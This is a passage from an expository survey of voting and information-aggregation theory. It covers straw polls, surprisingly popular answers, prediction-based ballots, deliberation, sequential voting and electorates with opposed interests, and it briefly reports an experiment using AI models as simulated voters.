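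In this small example the poll doesn't change the result. A needs 11 of the 20 votes to win anyway, so a single vote in which the contingent voters followed their signals would always pick the same option as with the poll, with a fidelity of 0.76. The poll becomes useful in a larger electorate with the same mix. With 200 voters, the cutoff is 113.2, but A needs only 101 votes to win. A single vote with informative voting has a fidelity of about 0.69, because A usually wins in state L too, and the poll raises this to about 0.98.

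Differences in payoffs have little effect on contingent voting, though in a single sincere vote they can make everyone ignore their signals. A contingent voter who thinks wrongly accepting a proposal is three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it raises her cutoff by ln(3) ÷ ln(2.667), or about 1.1 votes, whatever the size of the electorate.

Voters don't need to find the exact cutoff either. With 200 voters, the poll should show about 122 votes for A in state H and 104 in state L, and any cutoff well inside this range separates the two states. Han and colleagues prove that, as the electorate grows, such cutoffs give an approximate strong equilibrium with fidelity approaching 1, even if voters use different cutoffs. One easy choice is the count that voters expected before the poll, 50 + 90 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 114.8, so that contingent voters accept if A does better in the poll than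 they expected.

### Why friendly and unfriendly voters don't spoil the poll

Friendly voters will vote A in the poll whatever their signals. This does no harm as long as contingent voters know how many friendly voters there are. Friendly voters can't gain by voting R, because in the poll it would make contingent voters less likely to accept, and in the second vote it would leave A with one vote fewer. For the same reasons, unfriendly voters vote R both times.

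Predetermined voters could make the poll more informative by voting according to their signals, but this would not be stable, because friendly voters would gain by going back to voting for A whatever their signals, to convince the contingent voters that the state is H. So, unlike in a single vote, strategies with high fidelity need not form an equilibrium.

The other half of the equivalence still holds. Every approximate strong equilibrium with a small enough margin has high fidelity in a large electorate, because contingent voters could otherwise gain by using the poll to learn the state. Predetermined voters can't prevent this by how they vote in the poll. For example, they could hide the contingent voters' signals by casting more A votes in state L than in state H, but the contingent voters would then vote against their signals in the poll and treat a low count for A as evidence for H.

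The poll adds a simple equilibrium but doesn't remove the complicated ones, because voters can always ignore the poll and play an equilibrium of the single vote in the second round. Han and colleagues treat the two rounds as one plan, which voters judge before they see their signals. They haven't analysed whether groups would still want to follow the plan once they know the poll result, because the standard tests for games in stages don't cover groups that deviate together.

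In small groups, voters may also misreport their signals because they disagree about how much evidence is enough. A cautious member of the 20-voter community would want 13 votes in the poll before accepting, while her colleagues want only 11. Even if she saw h, she might vote R in the poll to stop them from accepting on evidence she finds too weak. The same kind of disagreement undermines Coughlan's straw poll among jurors. In a large electorate, the count rarely falls in such a narrow range, so a voter gains almost nothing by misreporting.

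The procedure is also sensitive to mistakes about the mix of voters. In the community's 25:30:45 mix, contingent voters accept if A gets more than about 57% in a large poll. If the mix were actually 30% friendly and 25% unfriendly, A would get just over 57% even in state L, and the contingent voters would wrongly accept.

### A test with AI models as voters

Han and colleagues tested the single vote and the two-round vote on AI models that played recruiters voting on a candidate. Each election had 40 voters, of whom 5 were friendly, 3 unfriendly and 32 contingent, and the two states were equally likely. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Each voter was a separate copy of the same model, and its prompt contained its preferences, its impression of the candidate and the chances of each impression, given either as numbers or in vague words.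 Each condition had 50 elections, and both procedures used the same states and signals.

With unbiased signals, where the chance of h was 0.8 in state H and 0.2 in state L, every election reached the informed majority decision. The results with the biased signals of Example 2 were as follows.

| Model | Procedure | Fidelity, chances in numbers | Fidelity, chances in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Single vote | 0.56 | 0.52 |
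| DeepSeek R1 | Poll, then vote | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | Single vote | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | Poll, then vote | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Under the theory, fidelity would be about 0.55 if the 32 contingent voters followed their signals in a single vote, and about 0.90 if they voted informatively in the poll and then sincerely, with a cutoff of 27.6 votes. DeepSeek R1 came close to both figures when its prompts contained numbers. GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss with or without the poll.

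In one single-vote election, an R1 voter with a bad impression of the candidate calculated a one in three chance that the candidate was qualified. It thought the other voters would probably approve the hire, but it voted no sincerely, without trying to work out what a tie would imply. After a poll, many voters switched sides when the count contradicted their first impression, while others kept their original view.

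Both models were in use in early 2025, and models from late 2026 are far more capable. A stronger model might work out on its own that it should randomize in a single vote, but 40 copies would still have to choose similar probabilities. With the poll, they would have to choose similar cutoffs, which is easier because a wide range of cutoffs works.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

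One method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong also compares a count with what people expected. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The no answer therefore received more votes than people had predicted on average. Prelec and his co-authors call such an answer surprisingly popular and choose it.

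Giving more weight to confident voters can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. One demonstration uses simple models of two questions, the second of which is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that yes is right | 58% | 33% |
| Yes votes if yes is right | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if no is right | 67% | 17% |
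| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who voted yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who voted no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Right answer | no | yes |

The votes and confidence are identical for the two questions, but the right answers differ, so no rule based on votes and confidence alone could get both right. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because everyone expects more than 67% to say yes about Philadelphia and fewer than 67% to say yes about Columbia.

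The method works for ideal voters because nobody is sure of the state. Each voter's prediction is a weighted average of the vote shares in the two states, so it lies between them. In Example 2 with equal priors, a voter who has seen h expects 71% of the others to have seen h, and a voter who has seen l expects 67%. In a large electorate, the actual share is about 80% in state H and 60% in state L. So h is surprisingly popular in state H and l in state L, even though most voters see h in both.

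Real people are less consistent, but the method still helped. On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. An individual art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 artwork as expensive, while a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Majorities do worse here because most people know that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single answers to rankings of several options.

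The respondents in these studies had no stake in the answer. Prelec and colleagues warn that someone who wants an option to win could dishonestly predict a low share for it to make its actual share look surprisingly high. They suggest scoring people's reports to reward honesty. An election can't easily do this, so any reward for honesty has to come from the choice of winner.

### A ballot that asks for predictions

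Schoenebeck and Tao designed such a procedure for the hiring department. Each member fills in a short questionnaire. The first question has four possible answers:

- accept the candidate regardless of what colleagues think,
- reject the candidate regardless,
- more inclined to accept than before the interview,
- more inclined to reject than before the interview.

A contingent member uses the last two answers to report her signal, not her preferred option. If she thought there was a 10% chance that the candidate was good and now thinks it is 30%, she should say that she is more inclined to accept, even though she would still reject. Only contingent members answer the second question, which asks them to predict what percentage of the department will choose either of the two answers that favour acceptance. The chair then finds the winner in four steps.

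1. If more than half the members are friendly, accept. If more than half are unfriendly, reject.
2. Otherwise, count each friendly member as an h and each unfriendly member as an l.
3. Enter a prediction of 0% for each friendly member and 100% for each unfriendly one, and find the median of all the predictions.
4. Accept if the actual share of h is above the median prediction, and reject if it isn't.

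Suppose a large department is 40% friendly, 10% unfriendly and 50% contingent, with the signals of Example 2 and equal priors. Contingent members predict a share of 76% if they saw h and 73% if they saw l. Friendly members predict 0%, but they fill only the lowest 40% of the list, so the median is a contingent member's prediction. The actual share is 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 80% in state H and 40% + 0.5 × 60% = 70% in state L. It is above the median in state H and below it in state L, so the department accepts in H and rejects in L. If the average replaced the median, the friendly members' zeros would lower the benchmark to about 47%, and the department would accept in both states.

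Entering predictions of 0% and 100% for some members removes their reason to lie. A friendly member wants as many h reports and as low a median prediction as possible, and the chair already enters an h report and a prediction of 0% for her. She therefore can't do better by lying, whatever the others do. Contingent members nearly always get the option they want if everyone is honest, so they have almost nothing to gain by lying. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that honest reporting is an approximate strong equilibrium, with a margin that shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows.

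They argue that this makes the procedure suitable for small groups, but their formal guarantee is very weak for biased signals. With the signals of Example 2 and equal priors, it ensures 99% reliability only with about 10,500 contingent voters. The proof uses loose bounds, and the procedure actually performs much better. If all 101 members are contingent, fidelity is about 0.98.

The design extends to other thresholds. For a two-thirds rule, the chair uses the prediction two thirds of the way up the list instead of the median. With more than two states, the design needs a different second question. In the example with three risk levels, the chance of an upper signal is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the majority wants the policy only at the highest level. If people think the lowest level is by far the most likely, they may all predict that less than 0.4 of the signals will be upper. Upper signals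 would then be surprisingly popular at the middle level, and the policy would wrongly pass. Schoenebeck and Tao instead ask each contingent member what share of favourable reports she would need to want acceptance, and use the median answer as the benchmark.

Han and colleagues object that voters may not trust such an elaborate procedure. Their poll uses the same evidence, but each voter makes the comparison herself and never has to write down a prediction.

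### When nobody knows the mix of voters

Contingent members need to know the mix of voters to make good predictions. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that no procedure that ignores who submitted which report can remove this need. In their example, state H has a probability of 2%. One voter in six sees signal h in state H, and nobody sees it in state L. Half the time all voters are contingent, and half the time a third of them are friendly.

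Suppose the state is L and a third of the voters are friendly. These voters can all pretend to be contingent, each tossing a coin to decide whether to report h or l. About one report in six is then h, the same average share as when the state is H and all voters are contingent and honest. The spread in the number of h reports differs only slightly between the two cases, so any procedure's chance of accepting can differ by at most about 12 percentage points. A procedure that nearly always accepts in the honest case, as it should, must therefore accept at least about 87% of the time in the dishonest one.

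The deception requires a third of the electorate to act together without anyone knowing how large the group is. In a department where everyone knows which colleagues work in the candidate's field, those colleagues could not pass as neutral. The deception is a more serious problem for large anonymous elections, though it would also be much harder to organise there.

### Free discussion

Committees usually talk before they vote. Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any kind of conversation, public or private, over any number of rounds. They compare voting rules that differ in how many votes are needed to convict, and find that once people can talk, all of these rules have the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes, except the two unanimity rules (unanimous conviction and unanimous acquittal), which allow only some of these outcomes.

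Their example is a jury of four with equal priors and signals that are right with probability 3/4. Two jurors want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 0.4, and the other two, the strict ones, if it is above 0.6. Suppose first that they can't talk and that two votes are enough to convict. In one equilibrium, three jurors follow their signals and a strict juror always votes to acquit, so the jury convicts if at least two of those three saw h. If conviction needs three votes, the strict juror would always have to vote to convict to produce the same verdicts. But her vote would then matter only when exactly two of the other three had seen h. If she had seen l, the probability of guilt would be 0.5, and she would vote to acquit.

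In a discussion, the three jurors can report their signals, and the jury can agree to convict if at least two of them saw h. All four then vote for the agreed verdict. No single juror can change the result by voting differently, because three votes for the same verdict are enough under either rule. A juror's incentive to report honestly depends on how her report affects the agreement, not on the voting rule.

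*Deliberation and Voting Rules* attributes the equivalence to this last step, in which everyone votes the same way. The step is less convincing if some voters are friendly or unfriendly, since a friendly voter loses nothing by voting A whatever the group agreed. Gerardi and Yariv's more demanding version of the result therefore excludes committed partisans. They note that American courts try to remove such people during jury selection, but hiring committees don't. The argument also considers only one person deviating at a time. If two votes are enough to convict, two jurors who privately agree to convict can overrule the discussion, so the choice of rule matters again when voters can act in groups.

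Voting rules can also be equivalent without giving good results. A jury can talk and then ignore what people said, so the bad equilibria of a vote without discussion remain. By contrast, every approximate strong equilibrium of the two-round vote selects the better option in a large electorate.

Honest discussion is difficult when people want different things. *In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) finds that, when group members may have opposed preferences, everyone can be truthful in equilibrium only if people of every preference type expect a majority of the group to share their type. People who expect to be in the majority gain from giving the group better information, but those who expect to be outvoted would help their opponents by doing so. *Communication compatible voting rules* (2013) finds that when jurors don't know one another's standards of proof, full sharing of evidence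 is generally possible only if those standards differ very little, and that sometimes at most one voting rule allows it.

### Voting one at a time

A committee can also vote in sequence, so that later voters see earlier votes. In *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (2000), Dekel and Piccione showed that this extra information often makes no difference. If voters share a strategy that depends on their signals and is an equilibrium when they vote simultaneously, it is also an equilibrium when they vote in sequence, in any order.

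The three-voter committee in Example 1 shows why voting in sequence gives members no reason to change their strategies. In the simultaneous equilibrium, each member votes R after l, and A with probability 0.977 after h. If they instead vote one after another and the last member sees one vote for A and one for R, this is the tie she had already assumed in working out her strategy, so she has no reason to change it. If the first two votes are the same, the result is settled. The second member sees only the first vote, say an A. Her vote matters only if the third member votes R, so she too should reason from one A and one R. Since all members use the same strategy, it makes no difference which of the others cast which vote.

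Voting in sequence can therefore have the same awkward randomized equilibria as a simultaneous vote. Under unanimity, essentially all the equilibria are the same whatever the voting order. Under majority rule, a sequence can have extra equilibria, some of them slightly better. In the three-voter committee, the pooled signals favour A only if all three members saw h, but two votes are enough for A to win. Simultaneous voting reaches a fidelity of at most 0.825. In sequence, the members could agree that the first will vote R if she saw h and A if she saw l. If she votes A, the other two both vote R. If she votes R, they follow their signals, and A wins only if both saw h. This uses the evidence perfectly and raises fidelity to 0.8325, but the first member has to vote against her signal and the others have to know this. In a poll, she could report her signal, because her poll vote doesn't count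 towards the result.

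## Voters with opposed interests

The contingent voters described so far all want A in state H and R in state L, though some mind a wrong acceptance more than others do. But contingent voters can also want opposite options in each state. For example, a community may vote on a housing tax when nobody knows whether the tax will push rents up (state H) or down (state L). Landlords want the tax only if rents will rise, and tenants only if rents will fall. Economists call such preferences antagonistic or adversarial. Kim and Fey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences*, mention open primaries as another case, where the party's own supporters back the best-qualified candidate and voters crossing over from the rival party back the worst.

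If landlords are the larger group, the informed majority decision is A in state H and R in state L, as it would be without any tenants. But tenants gain from every mistake, so the equivalence theorem that Han and colleagues proved for aligned voters does not apply. Deng and colleagues worked out how large the landlords' majority must be for the right option to win when either group can act together.

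### What the larger group can guarantee

If tenants use their signals to try to outvote the landlords in both states, they lose in both because there are fewer of them. They do better if they all vote for one option regardless of their signals, so that they lose in one state but win in the other. Landlords need a strategy that works whichever option the tenants choose.

The important quantity is the share of landlords' votes that goes to the right option in the state where that share is smaller. Suppose the chance of h is 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L. Landlords who vote by coin toss give the right option half their votes in each state. If they lower the chance of voting A after l by 0.1 and raise it after h by 0.06, the right option's share rises by 0.02 in both states. Changing the two chances in any other proportion would affect the share differently in the two states. They can repeat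 this step five times, until the chance after l reaches zero. The resulting strategy, (0, 0.8), gives the right option 60% of landlords' votes in either state, and no other strategy guarantees more.

Call this guaranteed share M. When the two chances of h add up to more than 1, landlords should always vote R after l and sometimes vote A after h, and

M = (chance of h in H) ÷ (chance of h in H + chance of h in L).

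When they add up to less than 1, landlords should always vote A after h and sometimes after l. The formula then uses the chances of l instead:

M = (chance of l in L) ÷ (chance of l in L + chance of l in H).

In Example 2, M is 0.571 and the best strategy is (0, 0.714), which is also the strategy that the symmetric Nash equilibrium approaches in large electorates with common interests.

Landlords win whatever tenants do if their share of the electorate exceeds 1 ÷ (2M), which is 5/6 with the signals above and 7/8 in Example 2. The prior and the payoffs don't affect this threshold. With 901 landlords, 100 tenants and the first set of signals, landlords cast about 541 votes for the right option. It needs 501, so it wins with probability about 0.997 even in the state where every tenant votes against it.

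Deng and colleagues show that, above this bound, any profile in which landlords play their best strategy is an approximate strong equilibrium, with a margin that shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. They also show that every approximate strong equilibrium with a small enough margin selects the right option. If one didn't, as many landlords as there are tenants could cancel the tenants' votes by voting A as often as tenants vote R after each signal, and the remaining landlords could then decide the election.

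One step in the proof is less obvious than it looks, because landlords and tenants can both gain from the same change of strategy even though they want opposite outcomes in each state. Deng and colleagues give an example with two landlords, one tenant, equal priors and the signals above. A landlord gets 1 if A wins in state H and 5 if R wins in state L. The tenant gets 5 if R wins in state H and 1 if A wins in state L. If all three vote A after h and R after l, A wins with probability 0.84 in state H and 0.5 in state L. If all three ignore their signals and vote A with probability 1/3, A wins with probability 0.26 in both states. The switch raises each landlord's expected payoff by 0.31 and the tenant's by 1.34, because each side cares most about the state in which it wants R. Once the right option nearly always wins, landlords have almost nothing to gain from such a switch.

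### Why a smaller majority leads to a cycle

Now suppose landlords make up 80% of a large electorate, which is less than 5/6. They can still beat any one plan the tenants adopt, but not both plans at once. In the table, landlords always vote R after l.

| Tenants | Landlords' chance of voting A after h | A's share in H | A's share in L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always vote A | 0.6 | 56% | 44% | the right option |
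| Switch to always R | 0.6 | 36% | 24% | R in both states |
| Always vote R | 1 | 60% | 40% | the right option |
| Switch to always A | 1 | 80% | 60% | A in both states |

After the last row, landlords go back to 0.6 and the cycle starts again. Deng and colleagues prove that no approximate strong equilibrium exists at or below the bound. In every profile, some group can gain a fixed amount by deviating, about 1/8 when the states are equally likely and payoffs are whole numbers, so the theory doesn't predict who wins. In practice, the result would depend on which side learned the other's plan while it could still change its own.

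### A procedure that needs a smaller majority

Majority voting fixes the dividing line at one half, so when signals are biased, landlords must disregard some of their evidence to place the two states on either side of it. Deng and colleagues adapt the ballot of Schoenebeck and Tao to move the line instead. Each voter reports her type, her signal and a number, the cut, which should equal

(chance of l in L) ÷ (chance of l in L + chance of h in H).

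The procedure then takes the larger reported type and the median reported cut. It sets the state to L if the share of l reports is above the median cut, and to H otherwise. It selects the option that the larger type wants in that state.

If the chance of h is 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L, the cut is 0.4. Suppose 82% of voters are landlords, too few for majority voting to work. If the state is L and every tenant claims to have seen h, the share of l reports is 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41, above the cut. If the state is H and every tenant claims to have seen l, the share is 0.82 × 0.25 + 0.18 = 0.385, below the cut. Tenants can't move the median cut or change which type is larger, because honest landlords are more than half the electorate.

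The general bound follows from the same two cases. Let D be the gap between the two chances of h, which is also the gap between the two chances of l. Some cut will separate the states only if

landlords' share × chance of l in L > landlords' share × chance of l in H + tenants' share.

This simplifies to landlords' share × D > tenants' share, so landlords must make up more than 1 ÷ (1 + D) of the electorate. The same cut works for every majority above that bound, so voters don't need to know the exact size of either group.

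| Chance of h in H and in L | Landlords needed, majority voting | Landlords needed, new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 (Example 1) | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 (Example 2) | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 83.3% | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The improvement is modest, and it vanishes when signals are equally accurate in the two states, as in the last row.

Few people could state the cut directly, so Deng and colleagues propose a questionnaire that recovers it. It asks each voter what percentage of others she expects to report l, how likely she thinks state L is, and how she would have answered both questions had she seen the opposite signal. Suppose the priors are equal and the chance of seeing h is 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L. A voter who saw l then expects 41.7% of others to report l and puts the probability of L at 0.667. Had she seen h, her answers would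 have been 35% and 0.4. Dividing the difference in predictions, 0.067, by the difference in beliefs, 0.267, gives D = 0.25, from which the remaining quantities can be calculated. The method is demanding because voters must reason correctly about a signal they did not receive.

### Why no anonymous procedure does better

The proof relies on tenants posing as landlords. Suppose signals are correct with probability 0.8 in both states, so the bound is 62.5%, and 60% of voters are landlords. Tenants can choose between two plans. In both they claim to be landlords, but each tenant reports h with probability 0.05 in the first plan and 0.95 in the second.

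- If the state is H and tenants follow the first plan, the share of h reports is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5.
- If the state is L and tenants follow the second plan, the share of h reports is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.5.

The number of h reports also has the same spread in both situations, so in a large electorate, a procedure that ignores who submitted which ballot must accept about equally often in both. If it accepts at least half the time, tenants gain from the second plan, because they want A in state L. If it rejects at least half the time, they gain from the first. Honest reporting therefore can't be an approximate strong equilibrium that reliably selects the landlords' option.

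Deng and colleagues extend this to procedures in which voters don't report honestly, as long as voters of the same type use the same strategy. If such a procedure had a good equilibrium, one could build a second procedure that asked voters for their types and signals and played the equilibrium strategies for them. Honest reporting would then be a good equilibrium of the second procedure, which the first result rules out. Neither result covers procedures that ask voters how strongly they care.

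Their theorems also assume signals that are equally accurate in the two states, a case in which majority voting already reaches the bound. The imitation still works when signals are biased, though less perfectly. In Example 2 with 5/6 landlords, if all tenants claim l in state H and h in state L, the average share of h reports is 66.7% in both states. Only the spread differs, so any anonymous procedure's chance of accepting can differ by at most about 10 percentage points between the states.

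### When only small groups can act together

The cycle in the table occurs only if a large part of the electorate switches at once. In their paper on groups of limited size, Han and colleagues calculate the largest group that a good equilibrium can withstand below the bound for majority voting. In Example 2, that group is an eighth of the electorate for any landlord majority between 62.5% and 87.5%.

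Suppose 70% of voters are landlords, who vote A 90% of the time after h and never after l, and all tenants always vote R. A then gets 50.4% of the vote in state H and 37.8% in state L, so in a large electorate the right option wins in both states. Tenants can do nothing more in state H because they all vote R already. They could win in state L only if more than 12% of the electorate, or two fifths of all tenants, switched to A together.

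When landlords are barely more than half of voters, they can't give A a majority in state H if all tenants vote R. In the most robust equilibrium, about 30% of tenants always vote A and 70% always vote R, while landlords follow their signals. A then gets about 55% of the vote in state H and 45% in state L, so a bare majority in Example 2 is safe only from groups smaller than 5%. A bare majority can therefore get its way only if the minority is badly organised and happens to divide its votes in roughly these proportions.

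### Opposed voters who act singly

Opposed interests are less of an obstacle if every voter considers only her own vote. Suppose each voter is a landlord with probability 60% and a tenant otherwise, and each signal is correct with probability 80%. A voter gets 1 if the option she wants in the actual state wins and 0 otherwise. If landlords follow their signals and tenants vote against theirs, A gets 56% of the vote in state H and 44% in state L. A tie is equally likely in the two states, so a voter learns nothing about the state by supposing there is one, and nobody wants to change her vote. The right option wins in a large electorate, even though the landlords' share is below the 62.5% they would need if groups could act together.

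Changing only the tenants' payoffs introduces a bad equilibrium. Suppose tenants consider wrongly accepting A three times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so they want A only if they think the probability of H is below 1/4. An electorate of 1,001 then has an equilibrium in which all landlords vote R, while tenants always vote A after signal l and about 98% of the time after signal h. A gets about 40% of the votes in both states, so it loses even in H, where 60% of voters want it.

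The equilibrium depends on what a tie implies about the state. Slightly fewer tenants vote A in state H, because more of them see h there, so a tie is about 12 times as likely in state L as in state H. A landlord who has seen h multiplies the odds of H by 4 for her signal and divides them by 12 for the tie. The resulting odds are 1/3, a probability of 1/4, so she votes R. A tenant who has seen h reaches the same probability, which is her cut-off, so she is willing to randomize.

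Bhattacharya (2007), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, gave a condition for avoiding such equilibria under any voting rule: the set of voters who favour an option in one state must include the set who favour it in the other. Friendly, unfriendly and aligned contingent voters satisfy this condition, but landlords and tenants never do. The published version, Bhattacharya (2013), instead requires that when information shifts towards one state, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch to one particular option than away from it. The first example meets this condition because landlords and tenants change their minds at the same belief and there are more landlords. The second fails it because raising the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.3 turns tenants against A and moves no landlord towards it. Whether an election can go wrong therefore depends on both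 the size of each side and how much each side minds each mistake.

### Abstention among opposed voters

Kim and Fey add friendly and unfriendly voters and let everyone abstain. Some voters know the state for certain, and the rest know only the prior. Informed landlords outnumber informed tenants, so uninformed landlords face the swing voter's curse, and an uninformed landlord who is indifferent between voting for A and voting for R prefers to abstain. An uninformed tenant who is indifferent between the two strictly prefers to vote, because she gains if her vote prevents the result the landlords want.

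In one of Kim and Fey's numerical examples, 30% of voters are friendly, 1% unfriendly, 35% landlords and 34% tenants, and a tenth of each group knows the state. About 65% of voters want A in either state, because the friendly voters are joined by landlords in state H and by tenants in state L. Yet there is an equilibrium in which R wins in state L:

| In state L | A | R |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly and unfriendly voters | 30.0% | 1.0% |
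| Informed landlords and tenants | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Uninformed tenants | 0 | 30.6% |
| Uninformed landlords (95% of them abstain) | 1.6% | 0 |
| Total, as a share of the electorate | 35.0% | 35.1% |

The uninformed tenants' votes for R offset the friendly lead, and a few uninformed landlords close the remaining gap, so the informed voters decide the election. Since informed landlords slightly outnumber informed tenants, R wins although 64% of voters would reject it if they knew the state. By choosing the group sizes, Kim and Fey can raise this share as high as two thirds.

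The failure is less serious than that figure suggests. The margin is a tenth of a percentage point, so R wins reliably only in an electorate of several million. The same voters also have an equilibrium in which uninformed tenants vote A, uninformed landlords vote R, and A wins in both states, as it should. Kim and Fey also show that the failure can occur only in the less likely state and disappears when enough people are informed. In this example, informing 15% of voters instead of 10% would be enough. Deng and colleagues leave open what happens when all four kinds of voters can act in groups.

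### A reform that most voters would gain from

Voters can also come into conflict without belonging to known groups, if they are unsure which of them will gain. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) gives an example in which three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol, choose by majority between a reform and the status quo. Under the status quo, everyone's payoff is 0. Under the reform, two voters get 2 and the third gets −3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. A voter with no other information expects 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 from the reform, so she should want it. If all three knew who would lose, the reform would still pass by two votes to one.

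If each voter has a 5% chance of privately learning her own payoff, there is an equilibrium in which informed winners vote for the reform and everyone else votes against it.

1. Her vote matters only if Bella and Carol split. Suppose Bella is the one who votes for the reform.
2. Only an informed winner votes for it, so Bella must be one of the two winners.
3. One winning place is left, for Ann or Carol. Carol's vote against the reform says little, because she probably knows nothing either.
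4. Ann's chance of winning is therefore about 1/2 instead of 2/3, and the reform is worth about 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 3 = −0.5 to her. She votes against it.

The reform passes only if both winners are informed, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If the three voters announced what they had learned before voting, it would pass about 91% of the time. If each voter is informed with probability p, Ann's exact chance of winning in step 4 is 1 ÷ (2 − p), so the equilibrium holds as long as p is below one third.

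Unlike the landlords and tenants, voters here could escape the bad equilibrium by agreeing on a plan. If uninformed voters all vote for the reform, a lone vote against it must come from an informed loser. An uninformed voter therefore knows that if the other two votes are tied, she is a winner, so she votes for the reform. Before learning anything, all three voters would expect to gain by switching to this equilibrium, so the bad one isn't a strong equilibrium.

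Ali and colleagues show that the danger depends on how other people's good news affects one's own prospects. When the number of winners is fixed, another voter's gain lowers one's own chance of winning. When voters are mainly unsure whether the reform helps everybody or nobody, another voter's gain is good news for all, and every equilibrium selects the better policy almost surely if few voters are informed. The bad equilibrium is more likely to exist when losses are larger relative to gains, or when voters receive information about who in particular will gain. Information about totals, such as the effect on national income, can't create it.

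In *Information aggregation failure in a model of social mobility*, Acharya (2016) finds a similar failure in voting on redistribution. Low-income voters choose between the status quo and a more redistributive policy. The status quo offers them a small chance of becoming rich, but on average they would do better under redistribution. In one equilibrium the vast majority of them still vote for the status quo, and its probability of winning can approach one as the electorate grows. These voters know their true chances and vote strategically, but they vote exactly as naive voters would if they overestimated their chances of becoming rich. So voting records alone can't show whether poor voters who oppose redistribution are too optimistic about their prospects.

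## Signals and electorates that defeat majority voting

Elections can go wrong even when all voters want the same thing. By McLennan's argument, such voters always have an equilibrium at least as good as any other way of voting open to them. So if a large electorate of this sort picks the wrong option, either no strategy would have picked the right one, or a good strategy existed and the voters settled on a worse equilibrium.

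### A vote that no strategy can get right

Suppose voters must decide whether to replace an incumbent (option A) or keep her (option R), and they want to keep her only if she is a moderate. She is equally likely to be far left, moderate or far right. Each voter has an impression that she leans left or right. The share with a "left" impression is 80% if she is far left, 50% if she is moderate and 20% if she is far right.

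A strategy now consists of the chance of voting A after each impression, and A's expected share is

(share with a "left" impression) × (chance of A after "left") + (share with a "right" impression) × (chance of A after "right").

A's vote share is a linear function of the share of voters with a "left" impression, so its share when the incumbent is moderate is always halfway between its shares at the two extremes. If A has a majority at both extremes, it also has one when the incumbent is moderate.

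| Chance of voting A after "left" and "right" | Far left | Moderate | Far right | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | moderate |
| 0.8 and 0 | 64% | 40% | 16% | far right |
| 0 and 0.8 | 16% | 40% | 64% | far left |

If all voters use the same strategy, fidelity can't exceed 2/3, which they can reach by ignoring their impressions and always voting to replace her. In *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections*, Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga (2021) prove that letting voters use different strategies doesn't solve the problem either.

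An observer who saw the impressions of 101 voters, and replaced the incumbent if fewer than 35% or more than 65% were "left", would choose the better option more than 99 times in 100. But in an election each voter has to turn their own impression into a vote for or against her, and "left" alone is not evidence for either.

A poll before the vote would solve this, because an honest count would show everybody whether the impressions are close to an even split. Since the voters have common interests, McLennan's argument applies to the poll and the vote together, so some equilibrium does at least as well as honest polling would. Discussion is needed here even though the committee members want the same thing.

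### When the signals are rich enough

Barelli and colleagues give an exact condition for a good strategy to exist. With two options, the condition is that each signal can be given a score, possibly negative, so that the electorate's average score is positive in every state where A is better and negative in every state where R is better. If such scores exist, a good strategy is for each voter to vote A with probability one half plus a small multiple of her signal's score.

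No scores work for the incumbent, because if the average is positive at both extremes, the scores for "left" and "right" must add up to more than zero, which makes the average positive in the middle as well. Each state can be drawn as a point whose coordinates are the chances of the different signals, and scores work only if a straight cut separates the states where A is better from those where R is better.

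With more than two options, each option has its own scores, and in every state the option with the highest average score must be a best one. Barelli and colleagues call this the linear refinement condition.

A third possible impression can be enough to meet the condition. Suppose some voters find the incumbent centrist.

| Incumbent | "Left" | "Centrist" | "Right" | A's share if voters choose A two times in three after "left" or "right" and never after "centrist" |
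|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 70% | 20% | 10% | 53.3% |
| Moderate | 35% | 30% | 35% | 46.7% |
| Far right | 10% | 20% | 70% | 53.3% |

The right option now wins in all three states, with a fidelity of about 0.98 for 1,001 voters. Most voters still see a moderate incumbent as left or right, but the "centrist" signal only needs to be somewhat more common when she is moderate.

If there are at least as many signals as states, a good strategy exists for almost any signal probabilities. The exceptions are coincidences, such as when the mix of impressions about a moderate is exactly the average of the mixes at the two extremes. With more states than signals, a good strategy may not exist, and small changes in the probabilities may not fix this.

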